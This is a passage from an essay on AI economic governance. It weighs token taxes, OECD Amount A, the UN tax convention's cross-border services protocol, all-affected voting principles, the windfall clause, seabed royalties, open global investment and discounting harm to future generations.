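In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose that AI developers pay a tax set as a percentage of what they bill for tokens. The country where the customer uses the tokens would collect the tax, even if the model runs on computers elsewhere. Irwin and colleagues chose this rule so that countries without developers or advanced chips would share in the revenue.

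A developer could misreport its tokens, because outsiders see the model's answers but not all the work behind them. Irwin and colleagues would therefore have the cloud company that runs the model check the count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would audit the model from the inside. The largest cloud companies are American, so Kenya would depend on companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to report how much Kenyans used. When a business runs a model on its own machines, there is no cloud company to count the tokens, which Irwin and colleagues list as a problem researchers still have to solve. They also want rates to vary by language, since the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another.

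The token tax would apply only to final consumption. Irwin and colleagues exempt sales between businesses so that the tax doesn't discourage investment in AI, and most countries' value-added taxes work in a similar way. But the exemption leaves out much of what worries user countries. If an insurer in Manila replaced its clerks with a model, the Philippines would probably collect nothing on the tokens, because the buyer is a business. Free use would also go untaxed, because the tax is a percentage of the price.

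Many countries already make foreign companies collect value-added tax on digital services sold to residents. A token tax would be much like a higher rate of that tax for AI, so a country where AI is used could introduce one fairly easily. However, its own residents would probably pay most of it.

### Sharing the developer's profit

Taxes on revenue and tokens tend to fall on customers. The OECD designed Amount A to tax profit instead. It would let user countries tax part of the profit of the largest and most profitable companies, based on where those companies make their sales, even if they have no physical presence there. By 2021, over 135 countries had agreed to the plan that includes Amount A.

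The calculation starts with an ordinary profit of 10 percent of revenue, which stays under the existing rules. Anything above that is residual profit, and user countries may tax a quarter of it:

amount a country may tax = its share of sales × 25% × (profit − 10% of revenue)

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in revenue and $40 billion in profit. Of that profit, $10 billion is ordinary and $30 billion is residual. User countries may tax a quarter of the residual profit, or $7.5 billion. A country with 2 percent of the developer's sales may tax $150 million of this, so it collects $37.5 million if its tax rate is 25 percent.

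Most of that money would come from other governments, because the countries that now tax the profit would have to give up their tax on it to avoid taxing it twice. If the United States would otherwise have taxed the $150 million at its federal rate of 21 percent, it would lose $31.5 million, and the developer would pay only $6 million more. Amount A therefore mainly divides tax revenue between countries and is a poor way to make developers pay for harm.

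The United States can also block Amount A. Under the treaty text the OECD published in 2023, Amount A takes effect only when at least 30 countries that together hold 600 of the 999 points have ratified it. The points depend on where the largest companies have their headquarters. The United States has 486, so the other countries cannot reach 600 without it. Windfall Trust reports that Amount A has stalled, mainly because of American objections.

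Windfall Trust would expand this plan into what it calls a progressive global corporate tax, under which the most profitable multinationals would pay higher rates than ordinary companies. It would gradually raise the reallocated share of residual profit from 25 percent to as much as 50 percent. In the example, a country with 2 percent of sales could then tax $300 million of profit and collect $75 million. It would also raise the global minimum tax on large multinationals from 15 percent to perhaps 25 percent. Each country would still set its own rates for smaller companies.

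Windfall Trust roughly estimates that the higher minimum would raise at least $400 billion a year worldwide. User countries wouldn't necessarily get much of this, because the minimum tax isn't allocated by sales. The country where a company books its profit can usually collect the extra tax first, followed by the country where it has its headquarters. A developer that books its profit in Ireland would pay more to Ireland, even if most of its customers were in Brazil. Brazil would gain more from the larger reallocated share.

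Neither change is likely soon, since American multinationals are already exempt from much of the minimum tax. Windfall Trust concedes this and presents its plan as a long-term strategy. It argues that upheaval can make unlikely ideas acceptable, as when governments sent cash directly to citizens during the COVID pandemic.

The table compares what a country where the developer makes 2 percent of its sales, or $2 billion, would collect under each design. It assumes that the digital services tax covers all of those sales and that a quarter of them go to final consumers.

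| Design | Who decides | Who pays | Who benefits | Revenue in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% digital services tax | The user country | Largely local customers | The user country's treasury | $60 million |
| 10% token tax | The user country, with help from cloud companies | Largely local consumers | The user country's treasury | $50 million |
| Amount A | Governments by treaty, with an effective American veto | Mostly treasuries that tax the profit now | Treasuries of countries with many sales | $37.5 million |
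| Windfall Trust's plan | Governments by treaty | The same treasuries, and owners of very profitable companies | Treasuries of countries with many sales, and those that collect the minimum tax | $75 million, plus any minimum tax |

Countries that joined Amount A would have to give up their digital services taxes. In this example the country would lose $22.5 million a year by doing so, but it would be less exposed to American retaliation. If the developer made a loss, Amount A and Windfall Trust's version of it would raise nothing, while the digital services tax and the token tax would raise as much as before.

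### The tax convention at the United Nations

Many developing countries felt they had little influence over the OECD's rules, so they took the subject to the United Nations, where each country has one vote. In 2022, Nigeria proposed the first resolution on behalf of the African Group, a bloc of 54 states. Bajpai traces the resolution partly to a 2015 report, led by former South African president Thabo Mbeki, on money that leaves Africa illicitly.

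The UN General Assembly then voted by 111 to 46, with 10 abstentions, to start work on a framework convention (*Promotion of inclusive and effective international tax cooperation at the United Nations*, 2023). A framework convention sets out general commitments and leaves most details to later agreements called protocols. On December 24, 2024, it approved the terms for the negotiations by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions, in a resolution with the same title (UN General Assembly, 2024). The accounting firm EY (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Opposition fell so sharply mainly because EU members, which had voted against the 2023 resolution, abstained in 2024.

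The United States walked out when the negotiating committee first met, on February 3, 2025. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025), its delegates said before leaving that the convention's goals were inconsistent with American priorities and that the United States would reject the outcome.

The remaining countries spent most of that week arguing about how the committee should make decisions. France and four other European countries wanted it to decide only by consensus, and Singapore warned that few countries would adopt tax rules chosen by a simple majority. Ghana answered that developing countries would continue to have little influence under a consensus rule. The committee rejected the European proposal by 98 votes to 42, with 10 abstentions.

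Under the compromise, negotiators must first try in good faith to reach consensus. If they fail, decisions on the substance of a protocol need the votes of two thirds of the countries present and voting, while the convention itself needs only a simple majority. Frederik Heitmüller of the International Centre for Tax and Development notes in *A decision on decision making and no disputes on dispute resolution* that the two-thirds rule could also protect African countries if richer countries won over some Latin American and Asian governments. The rule covers only the current negotiations, so the convention's members could choose a different one for later protocols.

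Countries can settle the text by vote, but a treaty binds only those that ratify it. Thomas Piketty, the French economist, argues in Internazionale's *Un accordo sulle tasse può cambiare il mondo* (2026) that the convention will go ahead without the United States and that the majority does not intend to give rich countries a veto. He is right about adopting the convention, but adoption doesn't help Kenya collect tax from a company whose home country stays out.

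### The right to tax

Article 5 of the convention is meant to set out which countries may tax a company's cross-border income. The United Nations' *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026), dated January 22, recognised a right to tax for every jurisdiction where value arises, markets are located, companies generate revenue or economic activity takes place. Under that wording, Kenya could claim a right to tax an AI developer because the developer had customers there.

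The July 21 draft was weaker. In Tax Justice Network Africa's *Updates from the Fifth Session of the historic Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2026), African delegates complain that it referred to "economic contribution" instead of economic activity, and that governments would only have to "explore and pursue" a fair division. They also wanted the draft to join the possible grounds for taxing a company with "or" instead of "and". If a country had to show users, revenue and local activity all at once, a country that had only users could not claim tax from an AI company.

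Germany replied that the convention shouldn't create new rules for dividing taxes. Britain thought the draft gave too much to countries on the basis of their markets alone, and several other European governments wanted to leave the details to protocols. A separate article in the July draft would have required members to renegotiate an existing tax treaty in good faith if the other party asked, according to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026).

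The committee released another draft on November 16, and negotiators began discussing it in Nairobi on November 30. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a running account by a campaign group that supports the treaty, reports that Kenya presented new wording for the African Group on the second day. That wording would commit governments to a right to tax and to cooperating where their claims overlap. Pakistan objected that the November draft granted no right to tax.

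The Nairobi session was due to end on December 10, 2026. The committee plans three more sessions in 2027 before the General Assembly votes that September. Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?* predicts that developing countries will have the simple majority they need. It also reports that experts fear a "tax jungle" in which developing countries apply the new rules, rich countries apply the old ones, and companies refuse to pay twice.

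Most estimates of what is at stake come from interested parties. In August 2026, Tax Justice Network and a trade-union federation calculated that taxing multinationals where their real activity takes place would raise another $500 billion a year without higher tax rates. The figure depends on a strong version of Article 5, which governments have not accepted. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, published a study suggesting that a UN tax proposal would hurt poorer countries. The treaty's supporters dismissed the study's model as deeply flawed.

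### The protocol on cross-border services

The rules that matter most for AI are in a draft protocol on cross-border services, published on July 20, 2026. It covers "automated digital services", which a company supplies over a network with very little human involvement. EY's summary gives search engines, online advertising and cloud computing as examples. Access to an AI model would probably qualify too.

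In ICTD's *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services* (2026), Heitmüller explains that a country could tax a cross-border service if the payment comes from there, if the consumer or end users are there, or if users generate data there. Several countries could therefore claim the same income. For example, if a French bank pays for a model that its staff in Morocco use and that answers questions from customers in Senegal, all three countries could have a claim. Negotiators still have to decide which country's claim takes priority.

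They have also left the maximum tax rates blank. A company could choose to pay on its profit instead of revenue, which would answer the complaint that a revenue tax ignores costs. The protocol would also cover digital services taxes, so members would have to keep them within the agreed limits. The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, favoured such a common standard in *Towards a UN Protocol for Taxing Cross-Border Services in a Digitalized Economy* (2024), partly because it could reduce disputes between rich and poor countries.

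How much the protocol changes depends on whether it overrides existing treaties, which the draft doesn't settle. Heitmüller calculates that such treaties cover 81 percent of the world's imports of services but only 11 percent of low-income countries' imports of services. Many poor countries are therefore already free to tax foreign AI services, and a protocol with low maximum rates could make them tax these services less than they do now.

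In return, the developer's home country would help them. If Kenya charged a Chinese developer $5 on $100 of sales, and both countries had joined, China would subtract up to $5 from the developer's Chinese tax. The developer would then have less reason to raise its prices in Kenya. This doesn't work for OpenAI or Anthropic as long as the United States stays out, although the protocol could apply to American companies' subsidiaries that sell from countries that have joined.

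### Sales and harm

Home countries can object that buying a product doesn't give the buyer's country a right to tax the seller's profit. When a Kenyan farmer buys a German tractor, Kenya may charge value-added tax or a customs duty, but few people think it should tax the manufacturer's profit as well. The engineers and factories are in Germany. Similarly, most of the people who build American AI models, and most of the investors who took the risk, are in the United States.

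Supporters can reply that Kenya provides the courts, payment systems and communication networks that make the sale possible. Developers may also use conversations with customers abroad to improve their models. These contributions are real but hard to value, and they don't justify setting Kenya's share at a quarter of residual profit rather than a tenth. A better argument is that a developer can easily move its profit by transferring the rights to its software to a subsidiary in a tax haven, but it can't move its customers out of Nairobi. This reasoning also applies to tractors, and Amount A accordingly covers many companies outside the internet business.

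Sales are a poor basis for dividing tax revenue that is meant to compensate for harm. Suppose that AI-assisted attacks cost each of two countries $50 million a year. One has 2 percent of the developer's sales and collects $37.5 million under Amount A, as in the example. The other is poor and has 0.02 percent of sales, so it may tax $1.5 million of profit and collects $375,000, a hundredth as much for the same loss. Its hospitals may also be easier targets because they run old software and employ few security staff.

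Harm can also occur in a country where nobody uses the model. If an American retailer replaces a contracted call centre in Manila with a model, it uses the model in the United States. The American government would collect a tax on that use, while the Philippines would lose the jobs and the tax on their wages. If a thief in one country uses a model to steal from a clinic in another, the thief's country would be entitled to the tax. For a catastrophe that could harm people anywhere, a country's share of sales is almost no guide to how many of its people are at risk.

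A tax on use matches the harm more closely when local companies replace local workers, but it still raises little. Suppose a €5,000 AI subscription replaces a French employee whose job brings in €25,000 a year in income tax and social contributions. A 3 percent tax on the subscription would raise €150. A 10 percent tax would raise €500, or 2 percent of the revenue France lost.

Even so, taxing AI where it is used works better than taxing it only where the developer is headquartered. If the United States alone taxed the developer and kept the money, the two countries with losses of $50 million would get nothing. Taxing use gives one of them most of what it lost and the other a little. It also gives governments outside the United States and China some influence, since they can set the rate or offer a lower one to developers that pass safety tests. A country with many customers, such as India,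 could use that influence to get developers to address its concerns, but a country with hardly any customers could not, however badly AI might harm its people.

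## The view that everyone affected should have a say and a share

Under the all-affected principle, anyone whose interests are affected by a decision has a claim to take part in it, wherever they live. On this view, a country with hardly any AI customers should still have a say in how other countries tax AI, because AI may harm its people. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to Roman law and attribute much of its appeal to its simplicity. The principle is harder to apply when someone has to decide who gets a vote.

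### From a fishing quota to a world electorate

Robert Goodin, who defended special duties to fellow citizens in 1988, made the best-known case for giving everyone affected a say in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A group can't vote on who belongs to it until somebody has decided who may cast that vote, so membership has to come from some principle. Most countries use shared territory and history. Goodin thinks this seems reasonable only because people who live close together affect one another's interests. If so, the interests are what matter, and territory is a rough guide to them. For example, a government's limit on its own fleet's catch binds only domestic crews, but it also changes how many fish are left for foreign ones.

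Goodin argues that the natural reading of "affected", which covers only the people a decision actually affects, is incoherent because nobody could list the voters until the votes had been counted. For example, Congress might have to choose between doing nothing and taxing training runs to pay for better security in Kenyan hospitals. If it passes the tax, the decision changes Kenyan patients' lives, so they should have had a vote. If it does nothing, their lives go on as before, so they had no right to vote, even though their votes might have changed the result.

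Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. Whoever chooses the options also has power, so he then includes everyone whom any possible agenda could affect. Congress could spend the money on Kenyan hospitals or Peruvian schools, so Kenyans and Peruvians count. He concludes that the principle would "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world" (quoted in Lagerspetz 2015, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*).

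Goodin sees no problem with giving votes to people with nothing at stake. He argues that if everyone votes according to their interests, these people will vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters also act on prejudices and mistaken beliefs, and gives an example in which 1,000 affected people must vote alongside a million others. Even random votes would not cancel out reliably. If the million all voted by coin toss, one side would usually end up hundreds of votes ahead, and the 1,000 would lose about one time in six even if they all voted the same way.

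### People who must obey and people with much at stake

The main rival to this view is the all-subjected principle, under which everyone who has to obey a government's laws may take part in making them. Olympe de Gouges used it during the French Revolution when she argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they could also enter the legislature. Its practical advantage is that a government knows in advance who is subject to its laws.

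If the rule applied to each law separately, only the few developers that owe a training tax would vote on it. Its supporters apply it to a whole legal system. In the United States, it would give the vote to immigrants who live under American law without citizenship, such as the Filipino nurse in Chicago, but not to the Japanese patient whose records a thief steals with an American model, because American law requires nothing of the patient. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of the rule and suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle.

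In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose giving each person power in proportion to their stake in a decision, rather than an equal vote. Someone with no stake would get no vote. A person's stake is how much the decision affects how well their life goes, so feeling strongly about an issue does not increase it. On their account, equal votes in national elections make sense because citizens' stakes are roughly equal.

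Weighted votes have a bad history. Lagerspetz recounts that voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. The official reason was that public decisions affected large taxpayers more. If governments also measured stakes in AI in money, a founder who stood to lose $50 billion under Sanders's bill would have as many votes as 50 million people who each stood to lose $1,000. Brighouse and Fleurbaey avoid this by measuring stakes in human flourishing and allowing extra weight for people who are badly off. The founder would still be very rich after losing $50 billion, while $1,000 is about a year's income for someone who lives on $3 a day.

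### One tax and three electorates

The three rules can lead to different decisions about the same tax. The table shows an imaginary world of 100 people, 4 of them American, about the real proportion. The United States is considering a tax on training runs that would pay for safety tests. The tests would protect some people from cyberattacks, while the tax would make AI more expensive for others. Everyone votes in their own interest, and those with nothing at stake split evenly.

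| Group | Effect on each person | Votes if only those subject to US law take part | Votes if everyone takes part equally | Votes weighted by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Americans who lose | −5 | 3 against | 3 against | 15 against |
| 1 American who gains | +5 | 1 for | 1 for | 5 for |
| 10 foreigners whom the tests protect | +8 | None | 10 for | 80 for |
| 50 foreigners who pay more for AI | −1 | None | 50 against | 50 against |
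| 36 foreigners with nothing at stake | 0 | None | 18 for, 18 against | None |
| Result | +20 in total | Fails, 1 to 3 | Fails, 29 to 71 | Passes, 85 to 65 |

If everyone has one vote, the fifty people with little to lose outvote the ten who most need the tests. If votes are weighted by what each person stands to gain or lose, the tax passes by 20, which is also its net gain. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that the margin always equals the net gain when each person's votes equal their stake and everyone votes accordingly, because the votes for the tax add up to the gains and the votes against it add up to the losses.

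In a decision about catastrophic risk, nearly everyone's life is at stake, so the proportional rule would give everyone's vote almost equal weight. This would lead to the same worldwide vote as Goodin's, with Americans casting about 4 percent of the ballots. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept something close to this, since they think their principle calls for some kind of world government.

### Disagreements about who is affected

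Somebody has to set the weights, and in the example that person would decide the result. If an official thought the tests were worth 5 to each of the ten foreigners instead of 8, the tax would fail by 65 to 55. Lagerspetz objects that weighting schemes assume people have already settled the questions that politics is mostly about, including who is affected and by how much.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that officials need to know only the size of each person's stake, not whether the person is for or against. For a dam, engineers can work this out from whose farms the water would reach, without asking the farmers' opinions. The method works badly for AI because the size of the stakes is what people disagree about, especially for catastrophic risk.

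*The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, describes a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power and let them choose how to divide it among decisions. No official would have to measure each person's stake. If each person had 100 points a year, a hospital manager in Nairobi might put 60 toward decisions on an AI tax, and a Norwegian with no interest in the subject might put none. But a poor person affected by AI, climate change and foreign trade rules would have to spread the same 100 points across more threats than a rich person faces.

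People also disagree about which effects should count. A religious believer may feel harmed because strangers abroad talk to chatbots, but most supporters of the principle would exclude this as none of the believer's business. Zimmermann (2017), in *Economic Participation Rights and the All-Affected Principle*, counts only morally weighty interests in well-being and autonomy, and judges them objectively instead of asking people what they want. Her test excludes the believer's complaint but leaves hard cases. A cancer patient in Lagos might die because a tax slowed the research that would have produced a cure. That patient has as weighty an interest as someone whom the tax protects from a biological weapon, but would vote against the tax. Foreigners would therefore not all want higher taxes on American companies.

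### Running the vote

No institution has a list of the world's voters, and many governments would refuse to allow a global election on their territory. Goodin concedes in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that creating a worldwide electorate may be politically impossible, and that even trying might be undesirable while people have so little sympathy for strangers. He still regards a vote for everyone as the ideal that real arrangements should approach.

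But Lagerspetz points out that if a vote for everyone isn't possible, it doesn't follow that the next largest group should decide. In the example, the United States might invite only countries with many AI customers to vote alongside it. That would add the fifty foreigners who would pay more and leave out the ten whom the tests protect, so the tax would fail by 53 to 1. The electorate would be more than thirteen times larger without making the people most at risk any better off.

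Governments could vote on behalf of their people, as they do in the UN tax talks and on a proposed levy on shipping. If each country had one vote, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would count as much as India's 1.4 billion. If votes were proportional to population, the governments of India and China would together have more than a third of the votes.

Some of those governments don't represent their people. Chinese voters can't remove the Communist Party, which has its own AI developers to protect. An unelected government may still share some of its people's interests. It has reason to protect hospitals from data theft and to avoid a catastrophe that would also kill its leaders, but much less reason to pass on money meant for displaced workers. Such a government therefore represents its people better when it votes on safety than when it receives compensation on their behalf.

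Organisers can also consult people directly instead of going through governments. In 2021 the Global Assembly chose 100 people by lottery, in rough proportion to the world's population, to discuss climate change before a UN summit. A similar assembly could give an opinion on AI taxes within months. It would have no power over Congress but would at least tell it what people abroad want.

Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, thinks we should ask what a group may do to others, whoever belongs to it, rather than whether more people should have a vote. If Americans have no right to expose Kenyans to a serious risk of death, they don't gain that right by letting Kenyans vote and then outvoting them.

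### Payment in place of a vote

Goodin also offers alternatives to a world electorate. Each country could decide only matters that concern its own people, but that would leave Congress little to decide about frontier AI. Or countries could keep their present electorates and pay outsiders whom their decisions harm, under international law they had all agreed to.

The best argument for payment is that it can protect people whom a vote would not. The ten foreigners in the example would lose a worldwide vote by a wide margin, but with a right to compensation instead, each could claim for the attacks that the missing tests would have prevented. One vote among several billion is also worth very little to the person who casts it, while a payment of $1,000 can rebuild a small business.

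A duty to pay would also change how Americans vote. They rejected the safety-testing levy in the earlier example because $90 of every $100 of harm it prevented was abroad. If they owed foreigners full compensation, rejecting the levy would cost them the whole $100, so they would accept the levy, which costs $30. Foreigners' interests would then count fully in the decision without foreigners needing a vote.

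Zimmermann gives the best argument on the other side. She points out that if only results mattered, a benevolent dictator would be enough. People without a say can't make anyone consider their interests, even if those who decide treat them well. They also lack public recognition as equals, and those who decide know less about their needs than they do themselves. A compensation scheme run from Washington would have all these faults. American officials would judge what counts as harm and how much it is worth, and a later Congress could stop the payments.

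Compensation also cannot repair every harm. A company can repay money stolen from a bank account, but it cannot compensate someone killed by an engineered virus, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to compensate. Even when money would cover the loss, paying it does not replace permission, just as leaving a fair rental fee on a neighbour's doorstep does not entitle someone to take the neighbour's car without asking.

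Payment is therefore a reasonable substitute for a vote when the harm is financial and a court or tribunal outside the home country's control sets the amount. It is a poor substitute when the risk is catastrophic, because people need influence before the harm happens. A share of revenue is an even weaker substitute because it doesn't depend on harm. If every Kenyan received $43 a year from American AI companies, a Kenyan whose savings criminals stole would get the same $43 as everyone else. The payments would also give Kenyans a reason to tolerate dangerous models, as a dividend would for American voters.

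It is easier to give foreigners a hearing than a vote. Lagerspetz rejects the all-affected principle for allocating votes, but he thinks that people significantly affected by a decision usually have a claim to be heard. They might have a right to be informed or consulted, to appeal or to sue. For an AI tax, Congress could publish an estimate of the harm it expected abroad and take evidence from bodies such as Japan's privacy regulator. It could also let foreign victims sue developers in American courts. The OECD's 1974 principles on cross-border pollution called for a similar right. None of these rights would let foreigners pass or defeat a tax, but Americans could grant them without a world government.

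### The windfall clause

Other schemes would give people abroad a share of AI's gains, whether or not AI has harmed them. O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues (2020) proposed one in *The Windfall Clause*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. AI companies would sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits to benefit humanity if those profits ever became extraordinarily large. The aim was for companies to sign early, while such profits were unlikely and the promise cost them almost nothing.

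The trigger depends on a company's yearly profit as a share of the whole world's output. In the report's illustrative schedule, the rates apply only to the profit within each band, as income tax rates do:

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit within the band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If the world's output is $120 trillion, a company owes nothing on its first $120 billion of profit, and very few companies have ever earned that much in a year. A company with $200 billion of profit would owe 1 percent of the $80 billion above that threshold, or $800 million. One with $2 trillion would owe $10.8 billion in the 1 percent band and $160 billion in the 20 percent band. Divided equally among everyone in the world, the total of $170.8 billion would come to about $21 per person.

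Companies choose whether to sign the clause, so it is not a tax. Its designers expected companies to value the goodwill of the public, their employees and governments, and argued that American company law allows directors to make such a promise. Its advantage is that it needs no treaty or vote in Congress. But the companies with the best prospects have the most to lose by signing, and a company that signs alone is at a disadvantage in competing for investors.

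No leading developer is known to have adopted the clause. OpenAI set a comparable limit in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned any excess to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit instead received a stake of about a quarter of the company. Windfall Trust's plan for a progressive global corporate tax pursues a similar aim through governments, which can compel unwilling companies to take part.

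### The common heritage of mankind

International law already gives everyone a share in one resource. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) calls minerals on the seabed beyond national borders "the common heritage of mankind". No country may claim them. A company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority to mine there, and the Authority has to share the financial benefits fairly, with particular attention to developing countries. Every member state has one vote in the Authority's assembly, though a smaller council makes many of the decisions.

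Like the all-affected principle, the rule gives all of humanity a claim, but for a different reason. People in landlocked Chad share in the seabed because nobody owned it before, not because mining affects them. AI models have always had owners, since companies built them with their own chips and engineers. The nearest thing to a common resource is the writing the models were trained on. If Sanders treated that writing the way the convention treats the seabed, he would have to pay people in other countries as well as Americans.

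A less famous part of the convention fits AI better. A coastal state may own the oil and minerals under its continental shelf even where the shelf extends more than 200 nautical miles from shore. In return, it must make payments through the Authority for other countries to share. It owes nothing for a site's first five years of production. It owes 1 percent of the value of the site's output in the sixth year, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7 percent. The state keeps control of the resource and most of the money, and the rest of the world gets a fixed share. A 7 percent charge on a developer's revenue of $100 billion would raise $7 billion. That is 85 cents for each person in the world, or almost $9 for each of the 800 million who live on less than $3 a day.

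The seabed rule also shows how much a common claim depends on powerful countries. The United States objected to the mining rules and stayed out of the convention. In 1994 other governments rewrote those rules largely to meet its objections. For example, they dropped a duty on companies to share their technology. The United States still didn't join. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under American law, including for the international seabed. By then the Authority had existed for three decades, but it had no mining royalties to share because no company had begun commercial mining under its rules.

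### Buying a share

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that foreigners buy a stake in the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI capable enough to transform economies and national security. These companies would sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, including America's rivals, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. Buyers would share in the profits and vote at shareholders' meetings. Shares with extra votes might go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI.

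Bostrom compares open investment mainly with an AI project owned by the US government, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Ownership by the American public alone would score about 0.96 worldwide, even if every American had an equal stake. Share ownership around the world scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly less unequal.

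People who own no shares would have nothing under either arrangement. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them. He also notes that taxes on the companies and their shareholders would pay for public services in many countries. But the model looks fairly equal only when compared with one that gives foreigners nothing, whereas a fund that paid everyone in the world the same amount would have a Gini coefficient of 0.

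Buying stock is also different from receiving a share of the gains. Someone who buys $1,000 of stock gives up $1,000, and does better than other investors only if AI earns more than the market expected. The stock could still work as insurance. If AI replaced a clerk in Manila, AI shares would probably have risen, and the clerk's holding would make up for some of the lost wages. But if the shares rose tenfold and the clerk could spend 5 percent of their value each year, replacing a $5,000 salary would take $10,000 of shares bought in advance, or two years' pay.

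Votes at shareholders' meetings would be allocated according to money, as in the Swedish and Finnish system but on a larger scale. Many small investors would not cast their own votes, because they own shares through funds. Three American fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. Bostrom likens these managers to elected representatives, since investors choose where to put their money. Unlike voting for a representative, though, choosing a fund manager requires money.

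Foreign investors would need protection from the US government, which could take their shares once the shares became valuable. Bostrom would therefore have the government promise not to nationalise the companies, force foreigners to sell or impose special punitive taxes. He would also put data centres in several countries, so that other governments could seize them if the United States broke these promises. Sanders's bill, which would take half of every foreign investor's stake, is the kind of measure the promises are meant to prevent. They might still allow a moderate tax that charged developers for harm, but shareholders would have a reason to call any new AI tax punitive. The promises could then protect a fund manager in Singapore at the expense of a Kenyan with no savings, who might have no way to receive a payment except through the tax.

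## What is owed to future generations, and who should pay for it

Governments could give a Kenyan with no savings a vote on an AI tax, or a payment from it, as soon as they agreed to, but they can't do this for someone who will be born in 2150. A larger jurisdiction could satisfy the matching principle for foreigners, who are excluded because of where borders lie, but it couldn't include people who don't exist yet. Goodin's rule of counting everyone whom any possible outcome could affect would give future people votes, but someone alive today would have to cast them.

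Future people can't pay a tax now either. They can pay only later, by inheriting debts or by inheriting less of other things.

### How much a later harm counts today

A government that charges for harm to later people has to decide what that harm is worth today. Economists usually shrink a later cost by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, called the discount rate:

value today = later harm / (1 + discount rate)^years

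In *A World Climate Bank* (2016), the philosopher John Broome and the economist Duncan Foley contrast two rates from the economics of climate change. They report that William Nordhaus took the risk-free rate of interest to be about 6 percent, while according to the British government's Stern Review, society should discount at 1.25 percent. Suppose an AI model will do $1 billion of harm in 100 years. That harm counts as $2.9 million today at 6 percent and $289 million at 1.25 percent. A corrective tax would be almost 100 times higher at the lower rate, even if everyone agreed about the harm.

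One reason for discounting is that invested money grows. At 6 percent, $2.9 million becomes $1 billion in a century, so a government could invest that sum and leave the victims enough to cover their loss. This justifies the smaller tax only if someone invests the money and doesn't spend it for 100 years.

Another reason is impatience, which economists call pure time preference. Someone who chooses a short holiday this year over a longer one next year lives with the result, but when a government discounts harm to people in 2126, the result falls on others. The mathematician Frank Ramsey called this kind of discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and it looks much like counting people for less because they are foreign.

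Future people will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. That is a fair reason to discount money stolen from a bank account in 2126, but not to discount a catastrophe, which could leave them much poorer than people are now.

### Victims who would not otherwise exist

Compensating later people also runs into the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit explains in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* with two disasters. In one, a lazy technician doesn't check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later it leaks, killing and injuring thousands of people. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born if the technician had checked the tank, so the technician made them worse off.

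In the other, a community chooses a risky energy policy. Life is slightly better for two centuries, and then a similar disaster happens. The policy also changes whom people meet and when they conceive children. A child conceived a month later is a different child, so after two centuries nobody alive would have been born under the safe policy. If the victims' lives were worth living on the whole, the risky policy was not worse for them, because without it they would never have existed.

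A national decision to slow AI down would change people's jobs, the cities they move to and the partners they meet, so, like the energy policy, it would affect who is born. Compensation normally puts victims where they would have been without the harm, but this is impossible for people who would not have existed without the choice that harmed them.

Parfit didn't conclude that the risky policy was acceptable. He compared two medical programmes. One would treat pregnant women to prevent a disability in 1,000 children a year. The other would advise women to wait two months before conceiving, so that 1,000 children without the disability were born instead of 1,000 different children with it. He was inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile, although cancelling the second would make no child worse off.

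By that reasoning, the case for preventing a disaster in 2200 is as strong as ever, but money set aside for its victims is closer to an inheritance than to damages. Some philosophers would still support a claim to damages because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes, they think a choice can harm or wrong people without making them worse off. The problem hardly arises for harm in the next few decades, since most of the victims are already alive.

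### Developers or later taxpayers

Under the polluter-pays principle, today's developers should pay for prevention because they create the risk. Later people would receive the benefit for nothing.

Foley (2007) argued in *The Economic Fundamentals of Global Warming* that the people who benefit from preventing climate change could pay for it instead. He and Broome later developed this into a plan that requires no sacrifice from anyone. Suppose prevention costs 10 now and saves later people 50. If later people repay 15, which covers the cost and interest, they still gain 35, and the present generation loses nothing.

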